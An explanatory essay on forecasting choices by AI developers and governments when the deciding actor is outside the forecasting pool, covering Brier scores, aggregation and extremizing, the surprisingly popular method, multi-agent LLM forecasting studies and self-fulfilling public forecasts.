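# Forecasting the decisions of AI developers and governments when they are outside the forecasting pool

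## What it means for the deciding actor to be outside the pool

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often depend on what a few people decide, such as whether a company releases a model, a government restricts it, or a legislature passes a bill. Probabilities for such events usually come from a forecasting pool, meaning the people or programs whose forecasts a survey, tournament or market combines. The deciding actor, which is the person, company or public body whose choice settles the question, seldom takes part. The pool has to estimate from outside what that actor will do, often while the actor keeps the relevant facts secret. Intelligence services have had the same trouble with foreign governments for decades, and their analysts have done some of the clearest thinking about it.

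In an invented example, a company named Northgate has trained a model named Heron, and on February 1 a forecasting site asks whether Northgate will release Heron to the public before April 1. The site also publishes resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. It might borrow them from Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events. Kalshi's terms for this kind of question count a release to only some paying members, but not a closed beta.

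Northgate's executives know the launch plan, the cost of running Heron and how nervous they are about it. Their staff each know some of the details: the safety team has the test results, marketing has the draft announcement, and the engineers know whether there are enough chips. Officials may have tested Heron by arrangement with the company, and only they know whether their department is considering restricting it. Journalists know what these people have told them. The outside forecaster has the public record, which means interviews with Northgate's executives, its rivals' latest releases and the length of time between its own earlier releases. Private information is anything the deciding actor or its staff know that the public does not, including plans and intentions. An insider is someone who has private information because of a job or a relationship with the actor.

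Something close to this happened in 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By late March the company had trained a model called Claude Mythos, and early-access customers were testing it. The public learned of it by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. Until then, a forecaster outside the company could not even have posed the right question.

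### From many views to one number

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that Heron is out before April 1. A single forecast is hard to fault, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten, so judging a forecaster takes many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur, and likewise for other probabilities.

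The usual measure of accuracy goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. To get a Brier score, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, one codes each outcome as 1 or 0, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, and averages over the questions. Lower is better. With two questions:

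- Forecast 80%, the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast 30%, the event does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average is 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Forecasters can be well calibrated while knowing very little, which matters a good deal when the deciding actor is outside the pool. Suppose companies meet 60% of their rumored release dates. An outsider who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Now suppose an insider can sort the same questions into a larger group (60% of them) where the chance is 90% and a smaller group where it is 15%. If she forecasts those chances, she is perfectly calibrated too, but her score is about 0.105. A pool's 60% forecasts can therefore come true 60% of the time even though the pool lacks most of the information an insider could have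 added.

Combining forecasts is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a panel. An organizer picks the respondents, asks each for a probability and reports the mean or the median. If five experts answer 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 49% and the median is 40%. Perhaps the expert who answered 90% has a friend on Northgate's launch team. The median would be the same if that expert had said 45%, so it reflects almost none of what the friend knows.

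In a tournament, forecasters answer dozens or hundreds of questions, revise their answers as news arrives, and receive scores once the questions resolve. The organizer can then give more weight to forecasters with good records. If the experts at 35% and 40% have the best records and count three times each, the combined forecast for Heron becomes 44%. This weighting favors people who are good at reading evidence, which is useful, but the organizer can't tell from a good record on elections who knows someone at Northgate.

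A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, often a dollar, if the event occurs. Somebody who gives Heron a 60% chance will buy at 40 cents, expecting to gain 20 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up. Somebody who thinks the chance is 25% sells. The price settles where neither side wants to trade further, and one can read it roughly as a probability. The CFTC (2026), the US regulator of these markets, describes the prices as reflecting participants' aggregate beliefs about whether the event will occur. Here the weights come from money: a trader who is confident and rich moves the price more than one who is merely right. (There are also formal limits on what any such formula can recover from its inputs, whoever supplies them.)

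### Four things the pool lacks

A pool without the deciding actor lacks private facts, the actor's goals and decision rules, any decision the actor has yet to make, and the actor's response to the forecast itself. Better access would supply almost all of the private facts but would help much less with the rest.

Kalshi's market on Mythos shows that the fact forecasters lack can be as small as a model's name. The contract paid if Anthropic released "a model called Mythos" to the public. At one stage Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, a page where users of the Solflare crypto wallet could trade the contract, displayed 87% for a release before October 2026 and 90% for one before January 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opened a model of this class to everyone on June 9, 2026, having at first judged such models too dangerous to release. Anthropic named the public version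 Fable 5 and gave the version named Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, so the contract did not pay. By September 1, buyers were offering 15 cents for the year-end contract and sellers wanted 24, according to *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, an article on a betting site (Hari, 2026). Anthropic has since brought out another version, which is still limited to vetted organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

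Anyone who bought the contract before that launch was right about what looked hard to predict, that a company so worried about these models would put one on sale within months. These buyers didn't know the label, which a fair number of Anthropic's staff must have known in the last days before the launch. Any one of those staff could probably have moved the price by disclosing it.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, called facts like this secrets, things "which you can steal". His example in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (Nye 1996) is the size of the warhead on a Soviet missile.

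An actor's goals are harder to determine, even after the actor has made its decision. Three days after the Fable launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that industry insiders and policy experts were in disbelief. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the same administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the ban was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security.

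The answer matters to a forecaster because the two motives imply different next moves. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, its competitors had little to fear. If officials would not tolerate any model with strong hacking skills and a known way around its safeguards, competitors could expect similar orders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that such a standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A frank talk with the right official might have revealed the motive. But officials have an incentive to give a respectable motive instead of the real one, and people within a government may want the same order for different reasons.

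Sometimes the actor's goals give it a reason to mislead. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, discusses the American error over Iraq's weapons in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. Analysts treated the matter as a technical puzzle with a hidden answer. Treverton suggests that they might instead have asked whether Saddam Hussein feared his neighbors more than he feared the United States, and so boasted of weapons he did not have. Collecting more of Saddam's statements would not have helped anyone who misunderstood why he made them.

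The June order also shows that one question can have two deciding actors, neither of which knows the other's plans. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government. The company still received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no specifics. Even a forecaster with perfect access to Anthropic's executives that morning would probably have thought the shutdown very unlikely.

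Other decisions have not been made yet. Nye called these mysteries and said it does no good to steal them "because the people you're stealing from don't know the answer, either". For example, Boris Yeltsin himself did not know whether he would still be in power in a year. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay in the CIA's journal, cites a senior analyst who said that even a seat in a target country's cabinet meeting would not tell him what the country would necessarily do. Too many people and interests affect the result.

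AI companies are in this position more often than the talk of secret roadmaps suggests. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an announcement about its restricted program for Mythos, Anthropic made general release of such capabilities depend on safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. No executive could have known the release date at that point. Inside access would still have improved a forecast, since the people building the safeguards knew how the work was going, but it would not have settled the date.

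Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage on mysteries. As an illustration, Nye supposed that open sources supply 80% of the solution to a mystery and secret sources 20%, with the shares nearly reversed for a country as closed as North Korea. He argued that an intelligence service fixated on stealing secrets can miss what any good newspaper reader sees.

More access would not stop the actor from responding to the forecast. Treverton observes that terrorists adapt to the gaps in a country's defenses, so the threat depends partly on the defender. A published forecast can likewise affect the outcome it predicts. If a market puts 85% on a ban of Heron, Northgate may hurry the launch, or cut the model's abilities until officials lose interest. Bringing Northgate into the pool would, if anything, make this worse, because the company would then help set the number it reacts to. Keeping the forecast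 private would help, but would also withhold it from everyone else who wanted it.

### Degrees of absence

"Outside the pool" covers several situations. At one extreme, nobody in the pool has any link to the actor. The forecast then rests on public evidence alone, which at least makes it easy to interpret.

More often, the pool includes a few junior employees, as real panels of AI experts include people who work at the leading companies. These employees may know that a model exists and roughly how good it is, but not whether the chief executive will approve the launch. Confidentiality rules may keep them from using even what they know in their answers. However, Semafor asked more than 100 firms, including banks and law firms, and found that few had explicit policies on prediction markets. OpenAI had one, and had fired a worker for breaking it. Private information occasionally seems to affect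 market prices. The Information described suspicions about four accounts that made over $13,000 by betting correctly on an OpenAI release date in December 2025.

An executive or minister can also be in the pool while a contract, the law or cabinet secrecy forbids her to share what she knows. She may skip the question, answer as though she had only read the newspapers, or let her inside knowledge shift her forecast a little. The organizer cannot tell which she did, so her participation is weak evidence that the pool has any extra information. Even if she uses what she knows, her answer hardly changes the median of a panel of fifty.

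Some markets exclude the actor on purpose. The rules of the Mythos contract barred trading by anyone with material non-public information about the release. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* found the same ban on a contract about Tesla's quarterly production. These bans protect ordinary traders from losing money to people who already know the answer. To the extent insiders obey them, the bans also keep the best-informed people from correcting the price.

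### Choices and trends

All of this matters more for some forecasts about AI than for others. The best model's score on some test next year depends on the work of thousands of people at competing companies, and no single change of mind shifts it much, whereas one meeting can decide whether a company will sell a particular model by April. According to The Washington Times (2026), Kalshi's risk score for new markets makes the same distinction, separating outcomes that depend on "a single individual or opaque group with broad discretion" from those that result from broad, decentralized processes or physical measurements.

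Bobby W. judges intelligence analysts to be very good at extending current trends but no better than chance at predicting breaks from the norm. A choice can also break a trend that looked purely technical. Nye's example was an Iranian bomb. By counting the facilities Iran could build for itself, one could estimate that a bomb was about ten years away. But the collapse of the Soviet Union raised the prospect of nuclear material and expertise being sold on black markets, and the estimate might then need drastic revision.

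Most release questions depend on both a developer's pace of releases and its choices, and it helps to estimate these separately. For the Mythos contract in September 2026, Hari put a rough 85% chance on Anthropic shipping another model of that class before the end of the year, and a 25% chance on the public version carrying the Mythos name if it did. The 85% comes largely from the company's pace of releases, which anybody can look up. The 25% is a guess about a choice, based on very few past launches, and it lowers the forecast from 85% to 21%.

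Kalshi ran a sister market that accepted any new public model of the class under either label, so traders didn't have to guess the name. Its November contract stood at 89 cents before Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 on September 1, and it paid out that afternoon. But even the regularity of releases depends on the people who control them. The June directive had kept a company off the market for nearly three weeks when it wanted to sell.

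## What combining forecasts can and cannot recover

If the site asks a thousand outsiders about Heron instead of five, their errors will tend to cancel out, and somebody may find a public fact that the others missed. But none of the thousand has seen Northgate's launch plan. Lacking that information worsens their combined Brier score by an amount that one can calculate, and adding more outsiders does not reduce it.

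### The cost of one missing signal

Let Y equal 1 if Heron is released before April 1 and 0 otherwise. Let F be everything anyone in the pool knows, and S a signal that only Northgate has, such as the minutes of its launch meeting. The best forecast the pool could make is p = P(Y=1 | F), the probability of a release given F.

With probability p the release happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². The expected score is therefore

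p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over all the situations the pool might face gives E[p(1 − p)], and no forecast that uses only F can do better. Reporting a number r other than p adds (r − p)² to the expected score.

Now give the pool the minutes. Its forecast becomes q = P(Y=1 | F, S), with an expected score of q(1 − q). Before anyone opens the minutes q is unknown, but its average given F has to be p, or the pool should have changed its forecast already. The average of q² is then p² plus the variance of q, which gives

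E[q(1 − q) | F] = p(1 − p) − Var(q | F).

So the signal lowers the expected Brier score by the variance of the forecast it would produce, averaged over F. Suppose the minutes would move the forecast to 90% or 10% with equal probability. Without them, the pool's forecast is 50% and its expected score is 0.25. With them, q is always 0.4 away from 0.5, so the variance is 0.16 and the expected score falls to 0.09. The remaining 0.09 comes from uncertainty that Northgate shares, because a test might still fail the night before the launch. Adding more outsiders leaves the expected score at 0.25 unless one of them has information that is not in F.

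The formula also explains the gap between the scores of the outsider who always said 60% and the better-informed insider in the earlier example. The gap equals the variance of the insider's forecasts, 0.135.

Rumors recover little of this unless they are very reliable. Suppose someone in the pool hears gossip about the meeting that is right 70% of the time. The pool should then forecast 66% if the gossip is that the launch is on, and 34% if the gossip is that it is off. The variance of these forecasts is only about 0.026, so the gossip improves the pool's forecast about a sixth as much as the minutes would have. Gossip that is right 90% of the time improves it 64% as much.

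An organizer can roughly estimate the missing variance by asking the forecasters what probability they would give if they learned that the meeting had approved a March date, and what they would give if it had not. Answers of 90% and 10% would justify considerable effort to find an insider. If the answers are 55% and 45%, the variance is only 0.0025 and the organizer can stop looking. Inside knowledge also helps less when the public evidence is already strong. If the forecast is 95%, even perfect knowledge cannot lower the expected score by more than 0.0475.

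### Forecasters who hold different pieces

The discussion so far treats F as one body of evidence containing everything the forecasters know. In practice, the organizer sees only the probabilities they report. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) developed a theory of this problem, called the partial information framework, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*.

Much earlier work treated each forecast as a measurement of one true probability with random error, which made averaging the natural way to combine forecasts. The partial information framework assumes that forecasters are calibrated and disagree because each has used a different part of the evidence. The best conceivable combination, the "oracular" forecast, uses all the evidence that any of them used. The "revealed" forecast uses only what one can infer from the numbers they reported, and it generally does worse.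 Neither forecast includes S. The framework treats anything outside the forecasters' combined evidence, including the minutes of Northgate's meeting, as randomness inherent in the outcome, like that of a coin toss.

Their simplest example has a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it, and it comes up heads, so the chance that it is the two-headed one is 2/3. Two forecasters both report 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched separate flips of that coin, it is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so the organizer can't combine them correctly without knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

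The overlap can make a large difference. A fuller version of the model represents the evidence that settles a question as a line of length one, and each forecaster sees part of it. Suppose five forecasters each see a tenth of the line, and all say 70%. By the model's formula, the combined forecast should be about 72% if any two forecasters share 90% of their evidence, 82% if they share half, and above 99.9% if they share none.

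Satopää and colleagues tested the formula on 123 questions from a tournament organized by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They used forecasts from 44 "superforecasters", whom the winning team had picked as its top 1% the year before. A simple average of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.132, and the new formula scored 0.123. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored 0.152. The formula's improvement of 0.009 required no extra evidence, but it is small next to the 0.16 improvement from Northgate's minutes in the invented case.

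### Extremizing, and when it backfires

Extremizing means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. The usual recipe works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit toward certainty. One averages the forecasters' log-odds, multiplies by a number a greater than 1, and converts back. If the average corresponds to a probability p, the result is

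pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

The right value of a is 2 for the two people who saw separate coin flips, which turns 2/3 into exactly 4/5, and 1 for the two who saw the same flip, which leaves the forecast unchanged. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. The method works because each forecaster is cautious about evidence that she lacks but her colleagues have, and a plain average preserves that caution.

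Outsiders forecasting Heron have mostly read the same interviews and leaks. Suppose they agree on 70%, and 70% is the right forecast given what they have read. Raising the odds to the power 2.5 moves the forecast to about 89%. The expected Brier score then worsens from 0.21 to 0.21 + (0.893 − 0.7)², or about 0.247, which is nearly as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50%. The adjustment would improve the expected score only if the forecasters' combined evidence justified a figure above about 80%.

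An outsider may be cautious because other forecasters hold some of the evidence, or because Northgate does. Extremizing removes this caution in both cases, but it is justified only when other forecasters hold the missing evidence. A pool that excludes Northgate can therefore become far more confident about the company's decision than any outsider has reason to be.

There is still a good argument for extremizing a little. Satopää and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever forecasters differ in how much they know, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt. But they note that teams of superforecasters, who work together and know a great deal, need hardly any extremizing. A forum whose members follow AI companies closely and read each other's posts probably resembles such a team, at least in how much information they share.

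*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) points out that extremizing requires choosing a pivot, the value to push forecasts away from, as well as an amount, and gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. For questions about AI, the choice of pivot can reverse the conclusion. Suppose governments restrict one model in ten after a safety scare, and the pool puts the chance that they will restrict Heron at 30%. With a pivot of 50%, an exponent of 2.5 lowers the forecast to 11%. With the 10% base rate as the pivot, the same exponent raises it to 76%. Forecasters' past answers to similar questions can supply both the pivot and the exponent, but there have been very few model bans to learn from.

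### Letting an informed minority win

Sometimes a few people in the pool do have the decisive fact, and averaging buries it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to dig it out, the "surprisingly popular" method. It takes four steps:

1. Ask everyone for a yes or no answer.
2. Ask everyone what percentage of the others will say yes.
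3. Average those predictions.
4. Choose the answer that got more votes than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect to be outvoted. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower, so "no" wins because it gets more votes than predicted.

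The theory behind the method involves two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes; because it is not, 60% do. Respondents know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the predictions, so the method selects "no". Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule using only votes and stated confidence can reliably identify the correct answer. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, and only respondents' predictions about other people distinguish them.

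Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote, and on state capitals alone it made 48% fewer. Most artworks are cheap, so even professionals hesitate to call an unfamiliar piece expensive, and a majority rarely does. The method helped by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

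For Heron, suppose 30 people out of 100 know that Northgate has just rented a large block of chips, which it would need only for a launch. They answer yes and predict that 20% of the group will do the same. The other 70 answer no and predict that 10% will answer yes. The average prediction is therefore 13%. Since 30% actually answer yes, more than predicted, "yes" is selected even though most people answered no.

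If only one person knows about the chips, "yes" gets 1% of the vote against a prediction of about 10%, and "no" wins. If nobody knows, "no" wins again, by almost the same margin. So the method can recover what informed people know only if there are more of them than the others expect. Prelec and colleagues say that the respondents' evidence limits the result. They suggest asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence", which accurately describes what any pool without Northgate can answer.

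Most of those 490 questions had answers that somebody could already have known. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on future events: 216 American football games, 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections and 465 basketball games. It compared the method with majority vote and the statistical models at FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website.

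| Share of winners predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, high scorers on a quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, high scorers on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly online fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

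The gains are small, and the method did worse than a plain vote among football participants as a whole. These results make sense if hardly anyone knew a decisive fact that the others didn't. The method may work better for a company's launch date than for a football game, because some people know the date, but only if enough of them answer the survey.

They would also have to answer honestly. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is a scoring system meant to encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers. It rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer, and it scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share of the vote divided by its predicted share. In the Heron example, "yes" earns about ln(30/13) = 0.84 and "no" about ln(70/87) = −0.22. If everyone else answers honestly, an honest answer has the highest expected score.

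However, the reward for honesty can be very small. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) restates two conditions from Prelec's paper under which the gap in reward between honest and deceptive answers shrinks toward zero. One is that the public already has good information about how people will answer. The other is that people give the same answer for different reasons. Both are likely with Heron, where a market displays the crowd's opinion all day, and one person says yes because of the chips and another because of the hype. A few points on a survey also wouldn't persuade an employee to answer if she could lose her job for doing so.

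A release question resolves on April 1, so the organizer can use the Brier score. The truth serum makes more sense for questions that never resolve, such as why the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic. If no one on the panel was close to that decision, the truth serum will reward panelists for honestly reporting their guesses.

### Track records, bias and noise

Track records can also help identify well-informed forecasters. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* mentions three common adjustments: correcting for detectable biases, favoring better forecasters and favoring newer forecasts. Newer forecasts matter a great deal when the actor is secretive, because a leak can make every earlier forecast out of date within hours.

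Selecting forecasters for their knowledge of a field sometimes improves the crowd's forecasts and sometimes adds almost nothing. Going by the quiz scores in the table, restricting the football vote to people who knew the sport raised its accuracy by about five percentage points, but restricting the election vote to people who knew politics gained only half a race out of 110. People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics did slightly worse as a group than the full sample.

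Identifying an insider by her record is harder still. Suppose each forecaster has answered five even-odds questions about Northgate. An insider may well get all five right, but in a pool of 1,000 people guessing at random, about 31 will too, and the organizer has no way to tell her from the lucky guessers. Northgate would have to make many more decisions before the organizer could distinguish knowledge from luck, and by then the insider might have changed jobs.

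The bias-information-noise model, which Satopää later developed with other colleagues, helps to show what weighting and averaging can fix. It attributes differences in accuracy to bias (leaning the same way every time), noise (scatter that has nothing to do with the outcome) and the amount of information a forecaster has. In a simplified version on the Brier scale, someone with bias b and noise variance v has an expected score of

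p(1 − p) + b² + v.

If p = 0.5, the bias is 5 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 15 points, one forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.275. Averaging 25 such forecasters with independent noise divides the noise variance by 25 and lowers the expected score to about 0.253. Correcting the bias as well would lower it to about 0.25, but neither step can bring it below 0.25. Better forecasters and better averages can therefore steadily improve leaderboard scores without reducing the largest term, which comes from missing information.

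### Groups of AI agents

Language models allow a cleaner test of pooling because a researcher can decide which agent gets which fact. Most of these tests borrow a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. Every member of a group gets the same set of facts, which point to the wrong answer, plus one fact that no other member has. The group can find the right answer only by combining these separate facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups talked far more about the facts everyone had than about those only one member had.

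*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the design into 65 tasks and tested 15 models on them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that the city across the river has hotels with supplies. Only one knows that the water is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release more. Single agents with all the facts got 80.7% of the tasks right, while groups with the facts split among them got 30.1% right, even after discussion.

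Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points among three agents and by less than one point among seven. The agents failed to bring up facts that nobody had asked about, but they could use the facts once they had them. When the researchers attached each agent's facts to its opening message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 4% to 93%.

A few recruited Northgate employees, one from each department, might together know enough to work out the answer and still not find it. They would need to share facts with each other, which their contracts forbid.

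*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had three agents discuss 250 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, over two rounds, with up to 20 documents per question. When all three agents read the same documents and shared their probabilities, they quickly converged, and their Brier score was 0.1815. When all three read the same half of the documents, each also read some of the rest that the others did not see, and they shared arguments and sources but not probabilities, their score was 0.1647.

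The researchers attribute most of this to the split in the evidence, but they also tested agents that all read the same documents and exchanged only arguments and sources. Those agents scored 0.1649 on the Polymarket questions, practically the same. On a second set of questions the split helped further, with a score of 0.2212 against 0.2426. So hiding the numbers may matter as much as dividing up the reading. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate, but not groups of copies of the same model.

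In every design, the three agents worked from one fixed set of documents. The paper states formally that an agent's revised forecast can carry no more information about the outcome than its own evidence and the other agents' messages combined. Always forecasting the share of questions that resolved yes would have scored 0.1782 on the Polymarket set, and the agents' forecasts after discussion improved on that score by about 0.014.

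Agents can also pool what they know by trading, without talking. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders private signals and let them trade a contract in 1,772 small markets. Together, the signals always determined whether the contract would pay. In the two easier set-ups, the typical market ended with a price close to the truth. In a harder one, the typical final price implied a 73% probability for the correct outcome, and in the hardest it implied 50%, which gives no information about the outcome.

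The hardest set-up requires a subtle inference. There are three yes-or-no facts, the contract pays if exactly two are "yes", and each trader sees the two facts assigned to the others. All three are in fact "yes". The first trader sees two yeses, cannot tell whether the third fact is a yes, and sets the price at 50%. The second leaves it there. If the third trader's own fact had been "no", the second trader would have known that the contract pays and raised the price to 100%. A sufficiently clever third trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that all three facts are "yes" and the contract is worthless.

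In April 2026 Galanis repeated the experiment with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did much better on the three easier set-ups. On the hardest, only 16.7% of their markets reached the right price, against 18.7% before. But the share that were confidently wrong fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, because these models tended to stay near 50% when they could not work out the answer, which is useful in a forecaster who lacks the decisive fact. Models have improved a good deal since April, and newer ones may well solve the puzzle, but they would still need each fact to be held by someone in the market.

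### What each rule assumes about the absent actor

We can compare the rules using the five experts' answers on Heron, which were 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 90%. Each rule gives a sensible answer if its assumption about Northgate's decision holds.

| Rule | Forecast for Heron | Assumption about Northgate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49% | Nobody in the pool has much better evidence about it than the rest |
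| Median | 40% | Someone with an extreme view of it is more likely mistaken than informed |
| Mean of log-odds | 51% | People with extreme views of it tend to have stronger evidence |
| Mean of log-odds, exponent 2.5 | 52% | The missing evidence is scattered among the five, and little of it is only at Northgate |
| Triple weight for the two best records | 44% | Skill on past questions carries over to this one |
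| Surprisingly popular | Needs a yes/no vote and predictions of it | More people know about it than the others expect |
| Market price | Depends on who trades and how much | Someone who knows about it is able and willing to trade |

Extremizing barely changes the average here because it is so close to 50%, but would change it a lot if the five had agreed on 70%.

If the expert at 90% got the date from her friend on the launch team, the best forecast is close to 90%, but every rule that yields a number gives 52% or less. Adjusting the formulas would not fix this, because the five numbers could be the same if she were just excitable. The organizer would have to ask her why she said 90%, and she would have to be willing to answer.

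## When the deciding actor reads the forecast or can profit from it

People at Northgate may be able to profit from a forecast about Heron, as well as react to it. For example, an engineer with a trading account may notice that a one-day delay would win her a bet.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event it describes. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible. A forecaster can adjust her figure for the public's reaction, but the public will then react to the adjusted figure, and so on. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later paper, calls this an infinite regress.

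Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that the regress can have an answer. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones. Let R(p) be the chance of the event once someone has published p. A public forecast is correct if p = R(p), and at least one such p exists whenever R is continuous (has no jumps). Herbert Simon proved much the same thing that year for election forecasts, which may attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof by drawing a line across a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

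Suppose officials lean on Northgate to wait, and lean harder the more the public expects a launch, so that publishing p makes the chance of a release 0.8 − 0.5p. Publishing 80% lowers the chance to 40%, and publishing 40% makes it 60%. The self-consistent forecast solves

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.53.

A forecaster who ignores the reaction and publishes 80% is wrong by 40 points, which adds 0.16 to her expected Brier score, as much as Northgate's secret minutes were worth in the earlier example. She could still find the right answer by correcting herself repeatedly, because the sequence 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on converges on 53%. This fails if the reaction is strong enough. If publishing p made the chance 1 − p, the self-consistent forecast would be 50%, but her corrections would alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

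A single actor's decision can easily break the assumption of continuity. Suppose Northgate wants to surprise its rivals, so it will release Heron if the published probability of release is below 50% and withhold it otherwise. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, because Northgate will release Heron, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, because it won't. No public forecast can be correct, even though Northgate's rule is simple.

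Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can avoid such jumps by randomizing. She could toss a coin and publish either 49.9% or 50%. Heron would then come out half the time, and her forecasts would pass any calibration test too coarse to distinguish the two figures. But the forecasts would be useless, because her Brier score would be about 0.25, while anyone who knew Northgate's rule could predict the decision perfectly from the published number.

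Forecasters usually don't know such a rule. If they think Northgate's cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, their estimate of the chance of a release falls smoothly as the published figure rises, and the two are equal at 50%. This self-consistent forecast exists only because they don't know the rule.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. That seems too optimistic when a single actor makes the decision. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that to find the right figure, a forecaster has to know R, which includes how far people will believe her, and that she may never learn it. For Heron, R depends on how Northgate makes decisions, and a pool without Northgate lacks that information. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found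 that even in well-behaved model economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### When accuracy rewards steering

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem to machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Developers usually deal with such shifts by retraining the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the world. If the effect is larger, retraining may never settle. In an example close to Northgate's cutoff rule, the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

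They also distinguish two goals a forecaster might have. A stable forecast scores best on the outcomes it helps to produce. An optimal forecast has the best score of all possible forecasts when each one's own effects are counted, and a forecaster may reach it by changing the world to suit the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

For example, suppose app developers prepare for Heron if the published forecast is 50% or more, which makes the launch easier and raises its chance to 95%. Otherwise they do nothing and the chance is 30%. Forecasts of 95% and 30% would both be accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21, and lower is better. A forecaster who cares about her score will therefore publish 95%, which is honest but helps to bring about the release. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that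 scoring rules that normally reward honesty can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids it in his model.

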